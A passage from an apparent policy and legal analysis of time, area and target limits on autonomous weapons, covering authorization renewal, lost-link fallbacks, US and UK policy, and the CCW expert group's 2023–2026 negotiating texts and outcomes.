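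A run of approvals without a refusal is weaker evidence that officers are not checking, because the facts may not have changed. If staff expect the facts to have changed in 1 renewal in 20, the chance of 60 justified approvals in a row is under 5%, so by then the headquarters should investigate. It can add a new camp to the picture in an exercise and see whether the officer notices. It can also look for unchanged settings. If the front has moved three kilometres but the box, the match score and the cap on strikes are the same as yesterday, somebody has probably copied them.

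None of these signs is conclusive. An officer watching an empty stretch of sea on radar may need only a few seconds to decide, and officers who know their superiors time their decisions can wait a minute before pressing the button.

More frequent renewal can make the problem worse. The next table shows how long a change, such as a new camp, goes unnoticed on average. It uses the same 12 munitions and invented figures for the share of changes an officer notices in the time available, and it assumes that a change missed at one renewal has the same chance of being noticed at the next.

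| Time between renewals | Time for each check | Changes noticed at each check | Average delay before the officer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 seconds | 20% | 45 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 70% | 28 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 90% | 37 minutes |

If an officer checks at intervals of *I* and notices a share *s* of changes, the average delay is *I* × (1/*s* − 1/2). On these figures, 30 minutes is the best of the three intervals, but the number of munitions matters more. An officer with three munitions would have more than three minutes for each check even at 10-minute intervals. If that is enough time to notice 80% of changes, the average delay falls to 7.5 minutes.

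### Conditions written in advance

Renewal needs a person in contact with the weapon. For weapons that have no such contact, or that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. Before a mission, a commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The simulation would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could think about each decision. The commander would then sign a directive on what the weapon may do.

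Devitt lists nine kinds of content for such a directive, including the terrain and weather it assumes, the missions it permits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The list is indicative, since each state would settle the details, but it includes no expiry time or rule for withdrawal. Devitt comes closest in suggesting that the weapon compare what its sensors detect with the baseline in the directive. A state could add a rule that the weapon must stop when the difference exceeds a set amount, but the weapon would still not stop for changes its sensors cannot detect, such as a ceasefire.

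The medical model also gives grounds for doubt. Devitt acknowledges much evidence suggesting that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and documents cannot anticipate every combination of circumstances. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, for which planning may be good enough, and that the machine won't depart from the agreement. But it will then follow the agreement even when the agreement no longer fits. Doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, but nobody can do this for a munition that is out of contact. Patients also accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander accepts them for people in the authorized area who haven't been asked.

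Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of directives, because writing the first one for each weapon would take a lot of work. Reusing a directive is a form of renewal, and it can become careless in the same way. Staff may write a directive for empty fields in winter and reissue it in spring with only the date changed.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a broader kind of delegation. They start from mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. An autonomous system would likewise act within the commander's intent without constant supervision. They argue that requiring direct human control wastes the speed of these systems and depends on continuous, high-bandwidth links that an enemy can disrupt.

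Delegation makes a weapon less dependent on its communications link, but it also makes it harder to determine when the delegation ends. A lieutenant who has lost radio contact and sees enemy soldiers singing in the road can guess that the war is over. The munition detects only warm vehicles that fit its profile. Hepworth and colleagues classify mutual trust as a principle that does not apply to machines, and shared understanding, intent and initiative as principles that apply only in some contexts. They also accept that a system is more likely to misinterpret its task and exceed its bounds in a complex environment. If a weapon cannot tell when the commander's purpose has lapsed, the commander has to attach a time, an area and a target class to the intent, which are the same limits that the commander over the farmland already has to set.

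### When the munition loses contact

A link to the munition lets a person notice a family beside a tank and call off the strike. It also gives the enemy signals to jam, and its transmissions may reveal the munition or its crew. Both risks depend on what the link carries. Live video may need two million bits a second, while a recall needs a few hundred bits in all. If the operator sends the recall at 100 bits a second with the same transmitter power, each bit carries 20,000 times as much energy as a bit of the video, which makes the recall far harder to jam. The munition can also receive a recall without transmitting anything itself.

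Such a one-way link can carry news of a ceasefire, but the commander cannot tell whether the munition received it, and nobody can view video from the munition. Staff can use a video link while it works and keep the slower one-way link for recalls. They can also put the transmitter some distance from the crew, in case the enemy traces it and fires at it.

If both channels fail, the designer or the commander must already have decided what the munition will do. One option is to end the permission to strike immediately. Nobody can then cancel the attack if something new becomes apparent, as Article 57(2)(b) requires, and the facts behind the authorization keep getting older. A weapon that follows the US rule to end an engagement or request operator input would also have to stop, since it can no longer reach its operator. The objection is that the enemy could then disable the weapons by jamming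 them. A jammer with a range of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, more than six times the farmland box, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomous weapons.

Another option when the link is lost is to let the munition continue until its time limit expires. The case for this is strongest when the commander judged every possible strike on the assumption that nobody could intervene, because that judgment did not depend on the link. An example is a short search for a fixed radar in an empty area. If the authorization was acceptable only because an operator would check for people before each strike, it has to end when the video is lost, because the operator can no longer check. The same munition can therefore need different lost-link settings on the same morning, depending on what the commander relied on at launch.

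A middle option is to hold fire and wait. The munition stops attacking, climbs or flies back to where it last had contact, and resumes only when a person renews its permission. This works well when jamming is patchy or hills block the signal, but it uses fuel and may let the target escape. The munition should not resume attacking just because the signal has returned, since the operator doesn't yet know what happened while contact was lost.

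A munition that stops or holds fire when it loses its link also has to distinguish a lost link from a brief interruption. Suppose the signal drops out once every five minutes on average, for an average of 20 seconds. If the munition ends its mission after one minute without a signal, about 70% of two-hour missions will end early unnecessarily. If it waits two minutes, only about 6% will, but it can strike during those two minutes with nobody able to stop it. It can avoid this risk by holding fire as soon as the signal drops and turning for home only after two minutes.

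The commander can also set a shorter time limit that starts when contact with the munition fails, as the 1907 rule did with its one-hour limit. Over the farmland, an order might allow two hours with a working link, ten minutes without one, and no attacks after 08:00 in either case. The ten-minute limit has to be based on how old the information is when the link fails. If the link fails at 07:40 and the pictures of the farmyards have not been good enough since 06:30, the authorization should end immediately.

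## Writing the limits into policy and law

An order that allows two hours with a working link and ten minutes without one binds only the staff who receive it. A government has to issue a policy if it wants all its commanders to set such limits, and governments need a treaty to bind one another. Some armed forces already have policies. The CCW's experts have spent years on a common text, in which a single word can determine whether a limit is binding.

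### National policy in the United States and Britain

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to ensure that a weapon would complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it couldn't, it had to end the engagement or seek new human input before continuing. The 2023 version extended this requirement to geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. The munition over the farmland would therefore have to end its engagement or seek new human input if it left the box, as well as when its two hours ran out.

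Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, still cites the version of 25 January 2023 and notes that it defines an operator as a person. The new input approving a longer search must therefore come from a human, not a second computer.

The directive sets no limit in minutes or square kilometres. It requires only consistency with what the commander intended, so a month-long search along a whole front meets this clause as fully as 15 minutes over a field, if that is what the commander intended. The clause also doesn't limit how old the commander's information may be. Other parts of US policy partly make up for this. People who authorize these weapons must follow the law of war, and most new types need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before units receive them. But officials don't repeat this review for each mission, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive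 it when the military need is urgent.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operational parameters beforehand can satisfy this requirement. When a mission relies on parameters set beforehand, the limits on time, area and target type are most of the human involvement, but the policy does not specify how tight they must be.

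A ministry can enforce either policy through its own chain of command, but it can also change the policy whenever it likes, and neither policy gives other governments anything to rely on.

### The limits in the CCW texts of 2023 and 2025

The CCW experts' 2023 report recommended that states limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations "when necessary", according to Digital Watch's summary in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That wording left each state to decide when limits were necessary. Little else survived the negotiations. In March 2026 a Pakistani delegate recalled that delegates at the end of the 2023 talks "ended up deleting almost everything", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record. They had sat until one or two in the morning asking one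 another what they could live with. The limits stayed in, which suggests that few governments objected to them in so weak a form.

The group met for 30 more days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a working draft that he revised after each round and called the rolling text. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the limits had grown from one sentence into a list. Under its third part, states "should" ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control through measures that include the following:

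- **7B.** Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- **7C.** Make sure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission.
- **7D.** Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.
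- **7E.** Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", to reduce the likely harm to civilians.

Clause 7B is close to the idea of a valid authorization, because it treats a limit as tight enough only if the people responsible can anticipate what the weapon will do. But the words "including by" make limits only one of several ways to meet that standard. A state could claim that it needs no limit on area because its tests and software let a commander anticipate the effects over 5,000 square kilometres.

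The "and/or" in 7D has a similar effect. A munition with a timed self-destruct charge and no radio receiver satisfies the clause, although nobody could recall it if a ceasefire began. To require both safeguards, the clause would have to say "and" instead.

Clause 7E appears to be the strictest, but it uses the term "military objects", which Additional Protocol I does not define. If the term means any military objective, the clause adds nothing to existing law, which already forbids attacks on anything else. If it means objects that are military in themselves, the clause rules out attacking a bus that soldiers have borrowed for an hour. The ICRC took the second reading, and in August 2026 cited 7E as an earlier version of the restriction to military objectives by nature. The phrase "defined perimeter" is also ambiguous. It plainly covers a box on a map, and it might cover a circle that moves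 with a ship, if a perimeter can be defined by its distance from a moving point.

The draft began with a reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so all of these clauses were provisional.

### What the 2026 drafts dropped and what the ICRC wanted back

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September. The July draft moved the measures on human control to paragraph 36, in four sub-paragraphs, and no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC called the measures on human control practical operational guidance and urged states to keep their level of detail.

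The ICRC asked for two insertions. A new paragraph 35 bis would have prohibited, "in all circumstances", autonomous weapons that target people. A new sub-paragraph 36(b) bis would have provided "that the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature" (LAWS is the CCW's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems). The first is a freestanding ban, but the second joins a list of measures for exercising control, so its force would depend on the verb introducing that list. If the verb stayed at "should", as in the December text, a state that let its munitions attack lorries would be ignoring a recommendation.

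Delegations spent much of the final week on the choice of verbs. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 3 September, In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. He removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because he could not find a verb for it. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand, the Philippines and Chile regretted the removal.

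The United States objected in the same week to paragraph 32, which prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. According to another United Nations transcript, the US delegate told the group that Washington could work with both concepts but would not support a new prohibition where existing ones already covered the matter. The paragraph matters for limits on time and area because it could prohibit an attack that lacks them. A commander who sets no time limit neglects only a recommendation under the list of measures, but may also be unable to anticipate the weapon's effects, in which case paragraph 32 would prohibit its use.

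The definition of an autonomous weapon also mattered, because the limits in the text apply only to weapons that meet it. One proposal would have excluded a weapon only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that the essential question is who determines the target. Suppose a navy sends a missile boat to strike one named warship at any time in the next two weeks. If only the choice of target matters, the boat is not an autonomous weapon, and no time limit on such weapons would apply to it, even though the warship might enter a crowded harbour in the second week.

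### What the group adopted in September 2026

The revised draft of 3 September still had a clause that In den Bosch described as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with "the necessary clarification to make it operational". This was probably the clause on limits, since limits were the 2023 report's main practical measure, but the transcript omits the letter of the sub-paragraph. Switzerland saw "a possible landing zone" in the draft, and Norway called it "razor-thin". India thought the list of measures had received less attention than the paragraphs before it and needed more discussion.

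In den Bosch then moved all the text on human control, including the list, to an informal, off-camera meeting that evening. The next day he suspended the last public session, asked the states to "stop the clock", and reconvened them at 19:30. They adopted the report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) in the early hours of 5 September, though it is officially dated the 4th.

Two statements give some idea of what the final text contains on control. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye referred to a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters, so the successor to clause 7C was still in the text that afternoon. About a week later, In den Bosch told the body preparing the review conference that the agreed elements require control and human judgment and specify how people exercise it, together with "relevant measures". According to the United Nations transcript, he did not list the measures.

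Published accounts of the last night focus on other losses. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer refers to design and development, covers only IHL where the drafts had covered all international law, and omits ethical considerations. It did not say whether the limits on target types, duration and area survived. Austria complained that "important paragraphs" had gone and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, without naming either. The paragraph on control in the adopted report is a better source for the agreed wording on duration or area than the December draft, which campaigners and lawyers often quote.

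One of the reported deletions affects the limits however they are worded. A text that covers only use is addressed to the commander, who can impose a limit only if engineers have built the means for it. A munition without a timer or an estimate of its own position error cannot stop at 08:00 or at the edge of the box, however clear the order. The remaining safeguard is the duty to review new weapons, which Türkiye placed in paragraph 37. Reviewers would close most of the gap if they checked whether a munition can enforce its own limits, but states conduct reviews differently and rarely publish them.

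Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the document as non-binding. The document matters because 128 states accepted it by consensus, so none of them can easily argue later that the subject is unsuitable for rules.

### The case for binding limits

Austria's main argument, which it made to the preparatory committee, is that states need legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". For example, American policy uses the commander's intention as the benchmark, while British policy uses a judgment about context. Two allies flying munitions over the same valley could be working to different limits without knowing it, and civilians there would have no way of knowing either.

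The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law because a text that "merely restates" IHL would not make the hard judgments easier. For example, repeating the duty to take precautions would not help a commander who already struggles to decide whether two hours over farmland is too long.

Belgium's delegate said in March that commanders need a clear framework because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong, and that weapons developers want guidance for the same reason. Soldiers, as well as humanitarian organizations, therefore have reason to want limits. A rule on search time, for example, would strengthen an officer's position when superiors want a longer search.

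Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told the group that meaningful human control requires users to understand how a system functions and to sufficiently limit its operation and effects. Pakistan defended the first requirement in more detail. It argued that people can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, meaning that it behaves as predicted consistently, and that nobody can investigate a strike or hold anyone accountable afterwards without traceability and explainability. Predictability and reliability also matter for limits on time and area, because a two-hour limit means little if the weapon may behave differently in the second hour.

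### The case for existing law and national choice

Russia, which wants states to decide for themselves how to control autonomous weapons, told the preparatory committee that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and that they can reduce harm. In the expert group, it objected that nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability mean or how to apply them, and it offered to work on definitions. The objection has some merit, since a weapon can be predictable over a desert and unpredictable over a town. It is weaker against limits on time and area, because hours and square kilometres need little definition.

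Russia also opposed a paragraph requiring states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, arguing that it interfered in domestic affairs. Pakistan pointed to the word "internal" and replied that each state could set up its mechanism as it liked.

The United States had argued in May 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term, that IHL does not require it and that states do not agree on its meaning. It wanted the group to spell out the core requirements of IHL instead, and specific measures that help implement them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Its objection to paragraph 32 follows from the same concern. If two rules cover the same conduct in different words, lawyers will argue that the second means something more than the first.

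The American objection is stronger against general phrases than against specific limits. Since 2023 the Pentagon has required its own weapons to respect a time limit and an area, with a fallback when either limit is reached. Accepting these rules internationally would change little about how US forces operate, but it would remove the freedom to loosen them later, which seems to be what Washington and Moscow most want to keep. According to Reuters, both favour national guidelines over binding international rules, and Washington sought flexibility on human judgment even in the non-binding text.

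Türkiye stated a more precise understanding on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it understands that paragraph 36(d) still lets a weapon act autonomously, for instance to protect itself or navigate, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It added that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of use and creates no new legal standards. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also said that words such as "must" reflect only the obligations each state already has.

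Much of this is compatible with the ICRC's view, which also accepts that a weapon may strike after a person has activated it. The farmland munition acts within parameters that a person authorized. But "previously" doesn't limit how old those parameters can be. Parameters from 06:00 this morning qualify, and so do parameters from last winter that staff reissued with a new date. Türkiye reads the clause as preventing the weapon from changing its own limits while leaving the state to decide what they are.

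Even that narrower protection depends on a threshold. The December draft barred "significant" modifications, and In den Bosch later switched to "material" because he found words like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. Suppose a headwind slows the munition, and its software extends the search from 120 minutes to 130 to finish the sweep. The extra ten minutes would hardly be material over an empty plain, but they may be the most important change in the mission if a school near the search box opens at 08:00. The simplest rule would let the software tighten limits but never loosen them.

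### Two more years

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots had counted 156 states in support of the 2025 resolution. These votes carry political weight but are not legally binding, and states that support "an instrument" at the General Assembly do not necessarily support a binding one in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. The convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

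Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November review conference start formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. A group of governmental experts will develop an instrument within two years and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "not closed". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, warned that postponing a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity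 at risk", according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Both reactions are reasonable. The group must now write an instrument, whereas under earlier mandates it worked only on the elements of one. But Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the issues left open in the last week, and the new mandate leaves the largest dispute, over the instrument's legal force, to the same states, which must still decide by consensus.

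States that lose patience could negotiate in another forum. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did so in 2007 and had a treaty 15 months later, but the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set much stricter limits, but several of the states that build the weapons would probably not join. Russia told the preparatory committee that taking the subject to other forums would be counterproductive.

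### Choosing the form of a limit

The experts now have to decide whether to fix a numerical limit, set a standard that depends on the circumstances, list the permitted targets, or require commanders to set and record limits for each mission. The table applies simple versions of these rules to three missions: the farmland munition, a ship's missile defence that stays switched on for 30 days at sea, and a fleet of munitions that searches for tanks along 100 kilometres of front for a month.

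| Rule | Farmland munition | Ship's missile defence | Month along the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 hours and 50 km² | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Only the time and area that the commander intends | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only if people can anticipate and limit the effects | Depends on the farmyards and the age of the pictures | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Only missiles, tanks, radars and warships | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
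| Staff set and record limits for each mission | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if staff record a month |

**A fixed numerical limit** is the easiest rule to apply. Staff can check it without a lawyer, engineers can build it into the weapon, and an investigator can compare it with the flight log. But it sets the same limit for places with very different risks. In the invented example used earlier, an hour over the town produces ten false matches and an hour over the evacuated district produces 0.02, a 500-fold difference. Commanders can also get around the limit. Twelve consecutive two-hour orders cover a whole day, and 25 munitions with boxes side by side cover 1,250 square kilometres, so the rule also needs a limit on total time and area.

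A single time limit would also be hard to negotiate well. Each state would push for a limit that allows the longest mission it wants to keep, and a state with warships would want weeks. A limit long enough for the open sea could then also apply to farmland, where commanders may treat the maximum as normal.

A numerical limit works better on the age of the information than on the length of the flight. Suppose the rule forbade any strike more than two hours after staff or a sensor last checked the area for civilians. The farmland authorization would have ended at 07:30, because the pictures dated from 05:30. A second munition launched on the same pictures at 07:00 would have had only 30 minutes. The ship could leave its defence on for a month, since its radar updates the picture of the surrounding sky every few seconds. The fleet along the front would have to stop unless somebody kept photographing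 all 100 kilometres. Two hours is far too long beside a village road, so the number could only be a maximum, and commanders would have to set a shorter limit where the facts change faster.

**A standard** avoids this problem by leaving the figure to whoever knows the place. Its effect depends on what it measures. The American standard measures the weapon against the commander's intention and allows all three missions. Paragraph 32 of the July draft measured the commander's plan against what people can foresee, which is more demanding and probably rules out the month-long mission along the front. Either kind of standard can outlast a change in technology, but neither gives an answer to an officer who wants to know at 05:50 whether two hours is too long. A court may answer years later, and it will allow for what seemed reasonable at the time. If nobody ever brings a case, each armed force's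 own lawyers decide what the standard means.

**A closed list of targets** can be very clear, because staff can tell in advance whether tanks are on it. The ICRC's category of military objectives by nature is a looser version that can cover new kinds of military equipment, but it leaves room for arguments about cases such as an unarmoured army lorry. A true list avoids those arguments until someone builds a new kind of equipment. Ground robots were rare on battlefields a few years ago, and states that had to agree by consensus on every addition would fall behind. A list also puts no limit on time or area, which is why it permits the month-long authorization along the front.

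The list has another gap, since a munition that may attack only tanks can still carry a profile that fits an excavator. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) argued for rules about the profiles, because every weapon that finds its own targets needs them. A rule could, for example, forbid profiles that use heat alone, or require shape and movement to match as well. Engineers can test compliance with such a rule on a range before any war. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people already works partly this way, since it covers any weapon whose profile represents a person. Other states would find compliance with a rule on profiles hard to verify, and Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data.

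**A duty to set and record limits** governs the procedure and leaves the content open. For the farmland mission, the record might contain these entries:

- the target class, the version of the target profile and the match score;
- the box, without the main road and the farmyards;
- no strike after 08:00, or more than ten minutes after the link fails;
- one strike;
- pictures of the area from 05:30, the date of the last map revision and the date of the profile's last test;
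- the name of the officer who approved the launch, and the time.

Staff who have to record when they last checked something will sometimes notice that they haven't. In the Minab case, an entry for the date when anyone last confirmed the building's use would have shown the approving officer that the information was years old. But US commanders there reportedly set aside warnings that some records needed checking, so an entry alone may change nothing. The duty to record the date is stronger if a blank or outdated entry makes the order invalid and the launch software rejects it.

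Records also help after a strike, when an investigator can compare the times of the last observation and the strike to see how old the commander's information was. Without a record, even a state that takes its duty to investigate seriously has to reconstruct the limits from memory. Human Rights Watch's account suggests that the agreed text no longer helps with this, because its reference to traceability has been removed. However, staff can record any limits they like, and armed forces will keep the records secret because they show what the weapon looks for and where.

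The four forms can support one another. A treaty could restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and apply a test like that of paragraph 32 to time and area. It could also require a record of each mission and an expiry that the weapon itself enforces. National manuals could then set numerical ceilings for different kinds of terrain and revise them as evidence comes in, which would be much quicker than amending a treaty.

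Military planners would object to publishing the ceilings. An enemy who knows that every munition must stop after two hours can hide tanks under trees until then, and one who knows the largest permitted area can guess how far to move. States could keep the figures secret and declare only that they have them, but other governments could not then tell whether a ceiling was two hours or two weeks.
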